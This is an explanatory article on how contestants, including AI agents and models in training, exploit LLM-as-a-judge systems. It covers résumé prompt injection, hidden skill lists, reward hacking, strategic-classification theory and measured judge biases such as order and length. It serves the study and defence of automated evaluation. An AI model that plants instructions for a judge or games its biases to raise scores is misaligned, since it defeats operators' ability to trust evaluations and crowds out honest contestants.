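# How AI Agents Exploit the Automated Judges of Other AI Systems

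## What an automated judge is and how contestants can influence it

An automated judge is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores, ranks or chooses among pieces of work. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Employers use automated judges to screen résumés, software teams use them to review code changes, and AI companies use them to grade other models' answers. They do so mostly because expert assessment is slow and expensive, while a model can quickly apply written criteria to thousands of submissions. *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026) cites reports that 45% of companies in the United States and 43% in Japan have adopted some kind of AI tool for hiring.

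A contestant is any party that submits work to the judge, whether a person, a person using AI, an autonomous AI agent or a model in training. Contestants want a good verdict, and the verdict depends on text they write. They therefore have a reason to find out what earns one, which may not be the same as doing the task well.

### The judge as a function

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the judge as a function:

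R = P_θ(X_n, C)

X_n is the set of n submissions. C is the evaluation context, which consists of the operator's instructions, the rubric (the written criteria for scoring) and sometimes a few worked examples. P_θ is the language model with its parameters θ, which stay fixed while it judges. R is the result, which may be a score, a label, a ranking or a choice, with or without written reasons. The operator controls C and picks the model, while the contestant controls one submission in X_n and tries to use it to influence R.

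Most of the judges discussed here are general-purpose models that receive their criteria in a prompt. The alternative is a reward model, which *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes as a learned function that maps a question and an answer to a single number. It learns unwritten criteria from examples of human or machine preferences and usually gives no explanation for its scores.

### One résumé, from file to decision

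A résumé reaches the judge only after software has turned it into text. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this step in a system that Alibaba runs across its business units. The software converts every file to PDF, extracts the text stored in it, and runs character recognition on the regions that contain only images. It then merges the two sets of text and puts them in reading order, which takes some work because about a fifth of résumés use several columns. A small language model extracts fields such as employer, job title, dates and degree from the resulting numbered lines. From then on, the system works with the extracted text, which may differ from what a person sees on the page.

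In the system that Xu and colleagues built for graduate hiring in Japan, the prompt gives the model a persona (a career adviser with 25 years of experience), a rubric, a few sample résumés with their grades, and then the résumé to be assessed. The model scores content, structure and language from 0 to 10, then rates the résumé's overall quality as high or low.

Recruiting products use the judge's verdict in different ways. Greenhouse's recruiting software sorts candidates into match categories from "Strong" to "Limited", and the company states that the tool never rejects or advances anyone automatically. The feature list in Workday's *HiredScore AI for Recruiting* includes an option that moves top-rated applicants straight to the hiring manager's review. But a screening system can influence which applications get attention even when recruiters keep the formal decision, as Roy, Majumdar and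 Deb (2026) point out in *Can AI Judge You?*.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

A judge can score one submission alone (pointwise judging, n = 1), choose between two (pairwise, n = 2) or rank several together (listwise, n > 2).

An operator can rank texts by sorting pointwise scores or by combining pairwise choices, but the two rankings can differ. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the example of a judge that scores answer A at 5 and answer B at 4 but does not reliably pick A when it compares them directly. Pairwise choices can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Because of such cycles, sorting N texts by pairs takes on the order of N² comparisons, against N for pointwise scoring, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). For 200 applicants that means 19,900 pairs, or 39,800 comparisons if the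 operator runs each pair in both orders to offset the effect of position.

Operators still use pairwise judging because its verdicts tend to agree better with human ones. According to the same paper, pairwise judges rely more on superficial traits such as length and tone, while pointwise judges are easier to fool with text written to deceive them. Al Masoud and colleagues report a plausible reason for this weakness in pointwise judges: a single all-purpose phrase can inflate the absolute score of almost any text, but in a comparison the attacker's objectives conflict with one another. A pointwise judge can also give every contestant full marks, whereas a contestant can move up a ranking only if a rival moves down.

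Even in pointwise judging, the effect of a change depends on the form of the question. Roy and colleagues asked four models to judge the same résumés in several ways, including a yes-or-no shortlist decision and a score out of 100. For a backend software job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. When asked for a yes-or-no decision, the same model shortlisted every version every time. Small changes therefore help a contestant get a yes only near the threshold, but they can help at any score when scores feed a ranking.

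### Why the judge is exposed

A prompted judge receives the operator's instructions and the contestant's text as one stream. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. Attackers once slipped commands into web forms and had databases execute them. Engineers solved this with queries that fix in advance which part is command and which is data, so the database can never run the data. A language model has no equivalent separation because it only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens so far. David C concludes that the weakness may never be fully fixed and recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that acts with its operator's authority but can be steered by someone else.

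Prompt injection, a term from 2022, is text placed in material a model reads to make the model serve the attacker's aim instead of the operator's. In many settings, an attacker has to plant this text on a web page or in an email and wait for a model to come across it. A contestant can submit it directly to the judge. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) observes that the person being evaluated supplies the input to the evaluation, as when an employer asks for a document from an applicant, who gains from a favorable reading.

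Barach also states a formal condition for the attack. Some piece t of the candidate's text must end up inside I, the part of the prompt that holds instructions. This condition is useful for thinking about system design, but it assumes that I has a clear boundary. An operator can mark the résumé as data and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it, which may well help. But the marks are tokens in the same stream as the résumé, and whether a given model follows them has to be tested.

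### Three routes of influence

The most direct way to influence a judge is instruction injection, which is prompt injection that tells the judge what to decide. It works only if the judge follows instructions from a source it shouldn't, and the contestant usually has to hide them too. For example, a recruiter who opened an applicant's file and saw the instructions would reject the applicant.

A contestant can influence a judge through presentation by changing a submission's length, tone, layout or description to suit the judge's biases, while leaving the substance alone. Nothing in the submission has to be hidden or untrue. Length bias is a judge's tendency to favor longer answers of equal quality, and self-preference is its tendency to favor text it wrote itself. A framing effect is a change in verdict caused by describing the same submission differently. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026)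 treats such biases as something a contestant can deliberately exploit by adjusting style and watching the scores.

The remaining way to influence a judge is through the facts it receives, which can be false or concealed. Barach treats false claims made in plain view as a problem of truthfulness and leaves them out of the threat model. Concealed facts are a newer research subject. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ. They distinguished instruction injection from data injection, which adds concealed content, such as a list of skills, without giving orders. About 1% of the résumés contained hidden text of either kind, and most of it was data.

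Zhang and colleagues guess at why applicants favor data, and the path of the résumé described above makes their guess credible. Software that sorts text into fields for skills and employment is likely to drop a stray command, but it will keep the name of a programming language. The applicants may not have reasoned this way, though, and many may have copied an old trick.

These routes need different remedies. Separating instructions from data more effectively would reduce instruction injection, but it wouldn't help against a hidden list of skills, because in plain text that list looks exactly like an honest one. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text would expose the hidden list. Neither measure would address the influence of presentation.

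### Where tailoring ends

Job applicants have always chosen what to stress, and they were writing for machines well before language models. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) recounts that early applicant tracking systems searched for exact matches of required skills and scored résumés by how often the terms appeared. Such filters could miss that "software developer" and "software engineer" name the same role, to use an example from Xu and colleagues. An applicant who truthfully repeated the job advertisement's wording was making up for this defect, which seems unobjectionable. Some applicants went further and hid keywords in their résumés, a practice Zhang and colleagues found in résumés from as early as 2019.

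The clearest principle for separating acceptable from unacceptable influence comes from Roy and colleagues, who treat candidate text as evidence with no authority over the screening rules. A judge can recognize that an unusual career satisfies a requirement, but only the employer has the authority to waive the requirement. This principle rules out instruction injection, whatever the applicant's merits. It doesn't settle much else, because a padded or concealed list of skills still takes the form of evidence.

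Another test for manipulation is whether the text is concealed. When Zhang and colleagues checked flagged résumés by hand, they counted a case as manipulation only if the text was in the file, was invisible or hard to see, and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence automated screening. By that standard, a hidden list of skills the applicant really has is manipulation and a visible lie is not, whereas a test of truthfulness would count only the lie.

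Presentation passes all of these tests, and it is the most disputed case. Style can't simply be dismissed as irrelevant, since employers often score it. The rubric that Xu and colleagues use gives credit for stating the conclusion first, keeping to a single selling point and avoiding typing errors. An applicant who has an AI system fix all of that is meeting the rubric's criteria. But the employer may have wanted those qualities as signs of how the applicant thinks and writes, and if so, they are now much less useful for that purpose, even though nobody has cheated.

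A more workable test is probably whether the operator would stand by the verdict after learning what influenced it. Most recruiters would accept that a résumé won because it was written more clearly, but few would accept that it beat an equally good one because it was longer. Reasonable employers will still disagree about many cases, and a contestant usually has no way to ask the operator.

### What contestants know, and who they are

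How much a contestant can influence a judge depends on what the contestant knows about it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's knowledge. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the model, black-box attackers can only submit inputs and see outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Most research on automated judges fits into four levels of knowledge.

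- **Nothing.** The contestant knows that AI screening is common and no more. Zhang and colleagues consider this the realistic position of a job applicant, who can neither see nor query the employer's system.
- **The type of model.** The contestant can rehearse on the same model or a similar one. NIST calls the underlying effect transferability: an attack built on a substitute often works on the target as well.
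- **The scores.** The contestant can submit, look at the result, adjust and submit again. Seeing a score helps more than seeing only accept or reject. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a machine-learning classifier.
- **A full copy.** The contestant can search for weaknesses offline, without limit and without anyone noticing.

These levels overlap. *JudgeStealer* is about extracting a judge's abilities from its outputs, so a contestant who sees enough scores may be able to train a local copy of the judge. An operator who publishes detailed scores to be fair to applicants could unintentionally help them do this.

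The kind of contestant matters as much, mainly because it determines the number of attempts. A person applying for a job sends one résumé and rarely learns the score. A person using AI can produce twenty versions and have a chatbot pick the best, which amounts to practicing against a substitute judge. An autonomous agent, such as a coding agent submitting changes to an AI reviewer, may receive written objections and resubmit until the reviewer approves.

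The extreme case is a model in training, which receives scores for a very large number of answers. Training makes high-scoring behavior more likely, whatever produced the score, so the model can learn to exploit a flaw in the judge without anyone intending to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure.

### What each kind of study can establish

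Research on these questions is young. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their 2026 review and selected 45, of which only eight concern attacks on the judge itself. The attacks in two of those eight require access to the judge's training data or rubric, which an ordinary contestant does not have. The count probably understates the field, because the review paired the phrase "LLM-as-a-Judge" with security terms in its search and included preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations. The search could easily have missed studies of hiring or peer review that use other vocabulary.

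Theory can show what follows if contestants know the judge and respond to it in their own interest, but its conclusions depend on those assumptions. Controlled experiments change one thing and hold the rest fixed, so they can show that a feature of the text caused a change in the verdict for the models and prompts tested. Roy and colleagues' test of 210 résumés is one such experiment, and it leaves out text extraction, recruiters' behavior and who finally gets hired. Many experiments on attacks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the verdict the attacker wanted, but each study defines success in its own way, so rates from different papers are hard to compare. Barach, for example, counts a success if the model followed the planted order, if the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or if the verdict moved to the most favorable class.

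Training runs show whether optimization finds a judge's weaknesses on its own. Simulations can follow a whole pool of contestants, including those who lose out when others adapt, but researchers decide much of how the participants behave. The screener in Barach's benchmark is a simulation that follows orders according to coded rules, so its results depend on those rules and do not measure how often a real language model would follow such an order. Tests on working products avoid that problem, but their results may no longer apply once the vendor changes the product.

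Field measurements record what people do, but often not whether it worked. For example, the résumés that Zhang and colleagues studied came without hiring decisions, so the study counts attempts. Tests of defenses are the easiest to misread because the result depends on how hard the attacker tried. NIST notes a history of defenses that seemed to work against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. It asks for evaluation against adaptive attackers, who know the defense or can test it, and who adjust their attacks to it.

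## What theory predicts when contestants adapt to a known judge

How much harm contestants do by adapting to a judge depends on what the judge's score contains. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's score is the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and the operator sees only the total. True quality is what the operator wants to measure. Bias is what the judge adds or subtracts for features unrelated to quality, such as self-praise or length, and it recurs whenever those features appear. Noise is random error. Wang and colleagues point out that true quality is usually unobservable and that a judge has many entangled biases, so the operator can't tell from a rising score which part rose.

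### Selecting on the score selects for error

An operator who picks the top scorers gets some submissions that are good and some that the judge happened to overrate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which quality and error (bias and noise together) are independent and both follow a bell curve. If the error averages zero, then

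expected quality = m + (s − m) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where s is the score, m is the average quality, and V_q and V_e are the variances of quality and error. Suppose average quality is 6 and the two variances are equal. A submission that scores 8 then has an expected quality of 7, and the other point is error.

This is fairly harmless. Expected quality still rises with the score, so the top scorer remains the best choice, and an operator who knows the variances can discount every score accordingly. But the formula covers only submissions written without the judge in mind. Contestants who adapt produce submissions with more bias than those the operator used to test the judge, so the old variances no longer apply.

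Contestants can also exploit noise, though less efficiently than bias. A contestant who resubmits the same work ten times and keeps the best score benefits from lucky errors. Exploiting bias doesn't depend on luck, because a feature that earned an extra point once will probably earn it again.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics. Keith Hoskin reworded the remark, and Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

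*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. Regressional Goodhart is the effect in the formula above. In extremal Goodhart, a measure that tracks the goal over the ordinary range stops tracking it at the extremes. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, people who know the measure work to exploit it. Contestants are adversarial in this sense, but they often succeed through the causal mechanism. For example, longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more, but a contestant can add words without adding content.

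The severity of the effect depends mainly on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that bell-curve errors cause only a weak version, in which the correlation between measure and goal fades slowly as selection becomes stricter. If errors follow a power law, so that enormous ones are uncommon but not negligible, the correlation can turn negative. Even for a measure that correlates at 0.99 with the goal, the paper advises against selecting fewer than the top 14%, whereas an employer who interviews five of 200 applicants selects 2.5%.

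Those results assume that error is unrelated to quality, which seems unlikely when the weakest contestants have the most reason to work on their presentation. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption. In what they call the benign case, quality and error both follow bell curves and quality varies more, so stricter selection keeps raising expected quality whatever the relation between them. They also construct a strong case, in which errors have a heavy tail and tend to be largest where quality is lowest. In that case, expected quality falls to its minimum as selection tightens.

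An ordinary bias toward long or confident answers is probably closer to the benign case. The all-purpose phrases that can inflate the score of almost any text look more like the strong case, since they produce rare, very large errors and contestants with weak submissions have the most reason to use them. However, these theorems describe the limit as selection becomes ever stricter, and a judge that scores out of 10 cannot make an unlimited error. It can still give a poor submission the same full marks as an excellent one.

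### Strategic classification

Goodhart's law doesn't specify who adapts, or how far. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury, here the operator, publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each possible submission. The Contestant starts with true features x, sees the rule, and may change x to y at a cost c(x, y) that both sides know. The best response is

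Δ(x) = the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so the Contestant changes x only if some acceptable y costs less than 2 to reach. The Jury's payoff is the share of contestants that the rule classifies correctly, judged by their original features. Because the Jury moves first and can predict the response, it should choose the rule that gives the highest payoff after contestants adapt.

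Hardt and colleagues use the example of a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books do well. Once parents know that the school counts books, they can fill the attic with unread ones. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the school wants pupils from homes with more than 50 books, and a place is worth the price of 30 books to any family. If the school asks for 51, families with as few as 22 will buy the rest. If it asks for 80, only families that already own more than 50 will buy enough to qualify, and the school admits exactly the pupils it wanted. But a family with 60 books, which the school wanted to admit anyway, has to buy 20 more that nobody will read.

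The higher bar works because every family pays the same for a book and values a place equally. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule from labeled examples for a somewhat broader class of costs, which they call separable. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier after even a small amount of gaming, although their estimate of the spammers' costs was only roughly right. With arbitrary costs the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that is only locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves it.

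Hardt and colleagues don't consider keeping the rule secret a robust alternative, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. An operator can also check what contestants claim. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, observe that without checks an operator can only give less weight to an easily faked feature or drop it, which hurts honest contestants whom the feature would have helped. In their numerical example, an applicant can reach the bar by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6 or by faking a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2, with a further penalty of 2 if caught. If the operator detects 5% of fakes, faking has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If it detects 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

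Audits of this kind are suited to detecting hidden or invented skills on a résumé, but an auditor has nothing to detect when a true statement is written in flattering prose.

### A toy example with two contestants

The school in the example can admit everyone who qualifies, but when contestants compete for a single prize, each one's best move also depends on what the rival does. In a toy example with made-up numbers, contestant A's work has a true quality of 7.0 and contestant B's has 6.5. Either can put a fixed amount of extra effort into presentation, which adds 1 point to the score and nothing to the quality. The judge makes no random errors, and the higher score wins.

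| Who invests | A's score | B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.0 | 6.5 | A |
| Only A | 8.0 | 6.5 | A |
| Only B | 7.0 | 7.5 | B |
| Both | 8.0 | 7.5 | A |

If both invest, the verdict is the same as if neither had, and both have paid for nothing. The worse work wins only when B invests alone. (Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with planted text, which helped less as more applicants used it.)

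None of the four rows is stable if the prize is worth more than the cost of investing. When neither contestant invests, B gains by investing. A then responds by investing too, so B's money is wasted and B stops. A then no longer needs to invest either. If they choose without seeing each other's choice, the only equilibrium is for both to randomize. Let k be the cost as a share of the prize's value. A invests with probability 1 − k, B invests with probability k, and B wins with probability k². When the cost is a quarter of the prize, the worse work wins one time in 16. When it is an eighth, the worse work wins one time in 64. Lowering the cost of presentation therefore makes this verdict more accurate, because A invests more often to defend its lead.

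That conclusion depends on both contestants gaining equally from presentation. Suppose instead that presentation adds 1 point for B but only 0.3 for A, perhaps because B has a better AI tool or because A's text was already polished. B can now reach 7.5, while A can reach at most 7.3, so B invests, A has no reason to, and the worse work wins every time. If A gains 1 point and B gains 0.3, B can't catch up and neither invests. B's worse work always wins only when B's gain exceeds A's by more than the half-point difference in the quality of their work.

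The school's remedy also fails when gains are unequal. Suppose the operator uses a pass mark and wants to admit only A. With equal gains, the operator can set the mark at 8.0, which A can reach by investing and B can't. With gains of 0.3 for A and 1 for B, B can reach every mark that A can.

### Unequal ability to game

The economics paper *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies a more general form of this problem. In its model, people differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can do more than that. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. An employer who gives written applications more weight may therefore learn less from them.

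Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, apply the argument to hiring. Their employer fills a fixed share of positions, sees credentials and work history, and has to infer everything else from materials that applicants write. An applicant of hidden quality x finds it harder to present as r as (r − x)/θ rises, where θ is the applicant's ability to manipulate. The employer can't see θ, and a higher θ doesn't make an applicant better at the job. As θ becomes more spread out among applicants with equal credentials, the socially best hiring rule converges on using credentials alone. Qian and Yu call this "strategic feature collapse", and they prove it for every possible rule, including randomized ones.

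Before that limit, written materials keep some value. Once the spread in θ is large, doubling it roughly halves this value. A simple scheme captures nearly all of the value that remains. It admits applicants with strong credentials without asking for written materials, and lets some of the others qualify through what they write. An employer that cares only about whom it hires may not adopt this scheme, because applicants do the work of writing and the employer loses nothing by demanding materials that no longer affect its choice.

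The proof assumes that, among applicants with equal credentials, manipulation ability is unrelated to hidden quality. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI assistance helps less able writers most, but it isn't clear how this affects their result. A tool that lifts weak applicants more than strong ones resembles the bad case in the toy example, but a tool that brings everyone's prose to the same standard also narrows the spread that causes the collapse. Which effect is larger depends on who has the tool and how well they use it.

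### A hiring model with free AI edits

*Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of hiring in which applicants edit their résumés with language models. It differs from Hardt and colleagues' game in several ways. Applicants give up nothing by editing. An edit leaves skills, experience and education alone but replaces the résumé's style (writing quality, vocabulary, grammar) with a random draw that depends only on the language model. Applicants don't know the pass mark, but they know which of their two versions scores higher, and they submit that one. The employer can set the pass mark but not change the scoring system, and it aims to accept as many qualified applicants as possible without accepting any unqualified ones.

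Cohen and colleagues prove that when two groups of applicants differ only in that one has a better language model, members of that group are at least as likely to pass as equally qualified members of the other. As a remedy, they propose that the employer run its own model on every résumé and count the higher of the scores before and after, which gives each applicant a second chance to pass.

A résumé whose original version falls short now fails only if both edits fail. Suppose the better model's edit gets such a résumé to pass 60% of the time, the worse model's 20%, and the employer's 50%. Adding the employer's edit raises the pass rates to 80% for the better model and 60% for the worse one, which halves the gap from 40 percentage points to 20. In general, adding the employer's edit multiplies the gap by the chance that this edit fails.

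The guarantee holds only if the employer can keep the old pass mark. The old mark is certain to work when the employer's model is no better than the best one applicants use, because it already excludes unqualified applicants even with the luckiest possible edit from that model. A stronger employer model might lift some unqualified applicants above the mark. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the gap disappears as the number of tickets grows, but the theorem assumes that the employer's model is at least as good as the applicants' best. An employer may therefore have to choose between removing the gap completely and being sure that the old pass mark still works.

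They tested the scheme on 520 résumés from the technology sector. When half the applicants to a project manager job used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and the rest used no model, the second ticket raised the share of qualified applicants who passed from 11% to 14% and cut the gap between the groups from 10 percentage points to 5. When the less privileged half used GPT-4o-mini instead of no model, the gap started at 4 points and fell to 3. The test used a scoring program that compares the words of a résumé with those of the job description, so it is weak evidence of how a language-model judge would react to a second edit.

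### Auctions

When an auction awards the contract to the lowest bidder, there is no judge to persuade, so a supplier can improve its chances only by lowering its price. If the buyer also sets a minimum quality standard and has a model check whether offers meet it, persuasion matters, but only for passing the check.

A scoring auction gives judged quality a larger role. *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) models firms that bid on both price and quality, which the buyer combines using a scoring rule. It shows that a buyer who can commit to a rule should reward quality less than the buyer values it. If the buyer can't commit, the only feasible rule is one that reflects the buyer's true valuation. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) shows that scoring auctions outperform several common alternatives, including price-only auctions with a minimum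 quality standard.

These models assume that the buyer can measure the quality a supplier offers. If a language model estimates quality from a written proposal instead, a bidder who benefits from the judge's bias can charge more. For example, if the scoring rule values a point of quality at $10,000, a bidder whose prose earns an undeserved point can charge $10,000 more and keep the same total score. This gives the buyer a reason to put less weight on quality, in addition to Che's, and weakens the case for preferring a scoring auction to a price-only one. How much it weakens that case depends on the size of the bias, which these models leave out.

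### Assumptions that language-model judges break

In Hardt and colleagues' model, the operator publishes a rule and knows how contestants will respond to it. An operator who writes a prompt for a language model knows the rubric but not the full rule, because how the model applies the rubric to a given text emerges only when the model runs. A contestant with enough attempts can therefore know more than the operator about how the judge scores. The operator may also be unable to commit to a rule, because a vendor's update can change the judge while the rubric stays the same.

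The assumption about cost also fails for style. In the book example, the higher bar separates families because each additional book costs money. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) similarly argues that job applications were credible signals because only able workers found them worth producing, and that generative AI has made them far easier to produce. When every contestant can adopt any style with almost no effort, a bar based on style can't separate them. Gaining real experience is as hard as before, so the theory still applies to features that a contestant can't produce by editing.

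Cohen and colleagues' model covers edits that take no effort, but it assumes that the score never falls when a feature improves, which isn't guaranteed when the judge is a language model. The additive formula at the start of this section also makes a questionable assumption, that bias can be subtracted. If clear prose makes a judge notice real merits it would otherwise have missed, the same edit increases both accuracy and bias.

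Instruction injection fits these models worst. In the models, contestants change their features while the rule stays fixed, but a contestant who plants instructions is trying to replace the rule. One can still express the attack in Hardt and colleagues' notation by treating the planted text as one more feature that leads to acceptance. But if the text works on a judge, planting it takes strong and weak contestants about the same effort, so moving the pass mark won't separate them. The remedy then has to come from outside the scoring rule, such as a check that removes the text before the judge reads it.

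Finally, the judge in the classic model evaluates each submission alone. In pairwise and listwise judging, a submission's result also depends on its rivals, so a contestant who gains nothing from the judge's bias can still win if that bias hurts a rival more.

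## Experiments on bias: length, order and self-preference

How much contestants can gain from a judge's bias depends on which biases real judges have and how large they are. Researchers measure these biases by changing only one feature that shouldn't affect a submission's merit and counting how often the verdict changes. They have used this method to vary how a code change is described and which offer a buying agent sees first, but they have studied an answer's length, position and author the longest.

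### Changing one feature at a time

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the design into CALM, a set of tests for twelve biases. In a typical test, the judge chooses between two answers to a question, one better than the other. A language model then alters one of the answers, for instance by padding it or adding an invented citation, and the judge chooses again. Other tests keep the wording of the answers and change something else in the prompt, such as by reversing their order or claiming that 90% of people prefer one of them.

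The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that survive the change. On its own it can mislead, because a judge sometimes gives a different verdict when it receives exactly the same prompt twice. Ye and colleagues therefore also report a consistency rate, the share of verdicts that survive a plain repetition. When they swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4-Turbo kept 82% of its verdicts, but it kept only 86% when nothing changed at all. For ChatGPT the figures were 57% and 91%. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract one rate from the other:

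excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

By this measure, the order of the answers changed about 4 in 100 of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts and 34 in 100 of ChatGPT's.

The design assumes that the substance stayed the same, which is hard to guarantee. A model that rewrites an answer in an angry tone may also make it less clear, and a judge that then changes its verdict may be right to do so. The results also depend on which answer the researchers alter. CALM pads only the worse one, so a judge that dislikes padding passes easily because it already preferred the other answer. Lukassen and colleagues padded each answer in turn, which is why their results for length look quite different.

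### Order

The 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues that introduced the idea of LLM-as-a-judge already raised the main concerns about it. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the paper found that LLM judges agreed closely with human judges, but were also influenced by an answer's position and favored longer answers and their own output.

Order bias was severe in the models of that period. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked three models to choose between two summaries of a news article, then swapped the summaries and asked again. GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%, which means Llama 2 was choosing mostly by position. Order bias was worse with more candidates. When Ye and colleagues gave their judges three or four answers, most of the judges kept fewer than half of their verdicts after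 a reordering.

Order bias between two answers has almost disappeared in the newest general-purpose models. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran most of CALM's tests on two judges from CALM's period and five current ones. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 for the 2026 models.

A typed decision model is a judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, which makes it about 37 times cheaper than a 2026 language-model judge. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested still had an order bias, with an excess of 8 to 24 in 100, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. An operator who switches to such a judge to save money may bring back a bias that is nearly absent in the more expensive judges.

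When a judge compares two answers, the operator can remove the order bias by asking the judge in both orders and averaging the two probabilities. This isn't practical for long lists, because ten résumés can appear in more than 3.6 million orders and the operator can try only a few.

Order bias gives contestants little to exploit, since they rarely choose their position. It mostly adds noise to the results, which hurts the operator more than it helps any particular contestant. Contestants could exploit it if something they control, such as the time of submission, determined the order.

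### Length

Contestants control the length of their answers, so a length bias is more useful to them than a bias involving something they can't control. Judges' preference for longer answers was well enough known by 2024 that Dubois and colleagues published a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that ranks chatbots with a language-model judge. But not all judges share this preference. When Ye and colleagues lengthened answers without improving them in the CALM experiments, some judges favored the longer versions and others disfavored them.

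Researchers can also measure length bias without rewriting any answers if they know which ones are correct. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines it as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a length bias of 20 percentage points.

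Human judges also prefer long answers, which makes it harder to call the same preference in language-model judges a bias. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of systems that hold spoken conversations, language-model judges favored longer responses by 17.3% and human judges by 12.9%. If human opinion is the standard, only the difference of about four points is an error by the language-model judges.

The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalize padding. The table gives the results for all seven language-model judges. The order column shows how many verdicts in 100 changed beyond what chance would explain. The padding columns show how many percentage points the padded answer's share of verdicts rose or fell.

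| Judge | Order swapped | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | −2 | −11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | −1 | −18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | −1 | −10 |

The prompt told every judge to disregard length. GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewarded padding on both the better and the worse answer. The 2026 models hardly reacted to padding on the worse answer, which they would have rejected anyway, but the better answer lost 10 to 19 points when it was padded. It is debatable whether this penalty is a bias, because padding makes an answer less concise and many human readers would also mark it down.

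Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after the researchers controlled for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. But nobody padded these answers, so the longer ones may have covered more, and completeness was one of the rubric's five criteria.

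The two results are compatible if current judges reward length that looks like content and penalize length that looks like filler. It is less clear how well they can tell the difference. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long clinical answers still received high scores after being matched with unrelated questions. Padding probably won't help a contestant judged by a current model and may hurt it, but extra detail that seems relevant probably still helps, whether or not it is useful.

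Tone and citations had even larger effects than length in the 2026 tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, including a cheerful one, lowered its share of verdicts by 55 to 77 percentage points, and adding an invented citation lowered it by 32 to 39. A judge has good reason to distrust an invented citation, so not all of the second drop is error. These features do little to help a weak contestant and mainly make a strong one lose comparisons it would otherwise have won. A contestant that knows about the penalty can avoid it by writing plainly.

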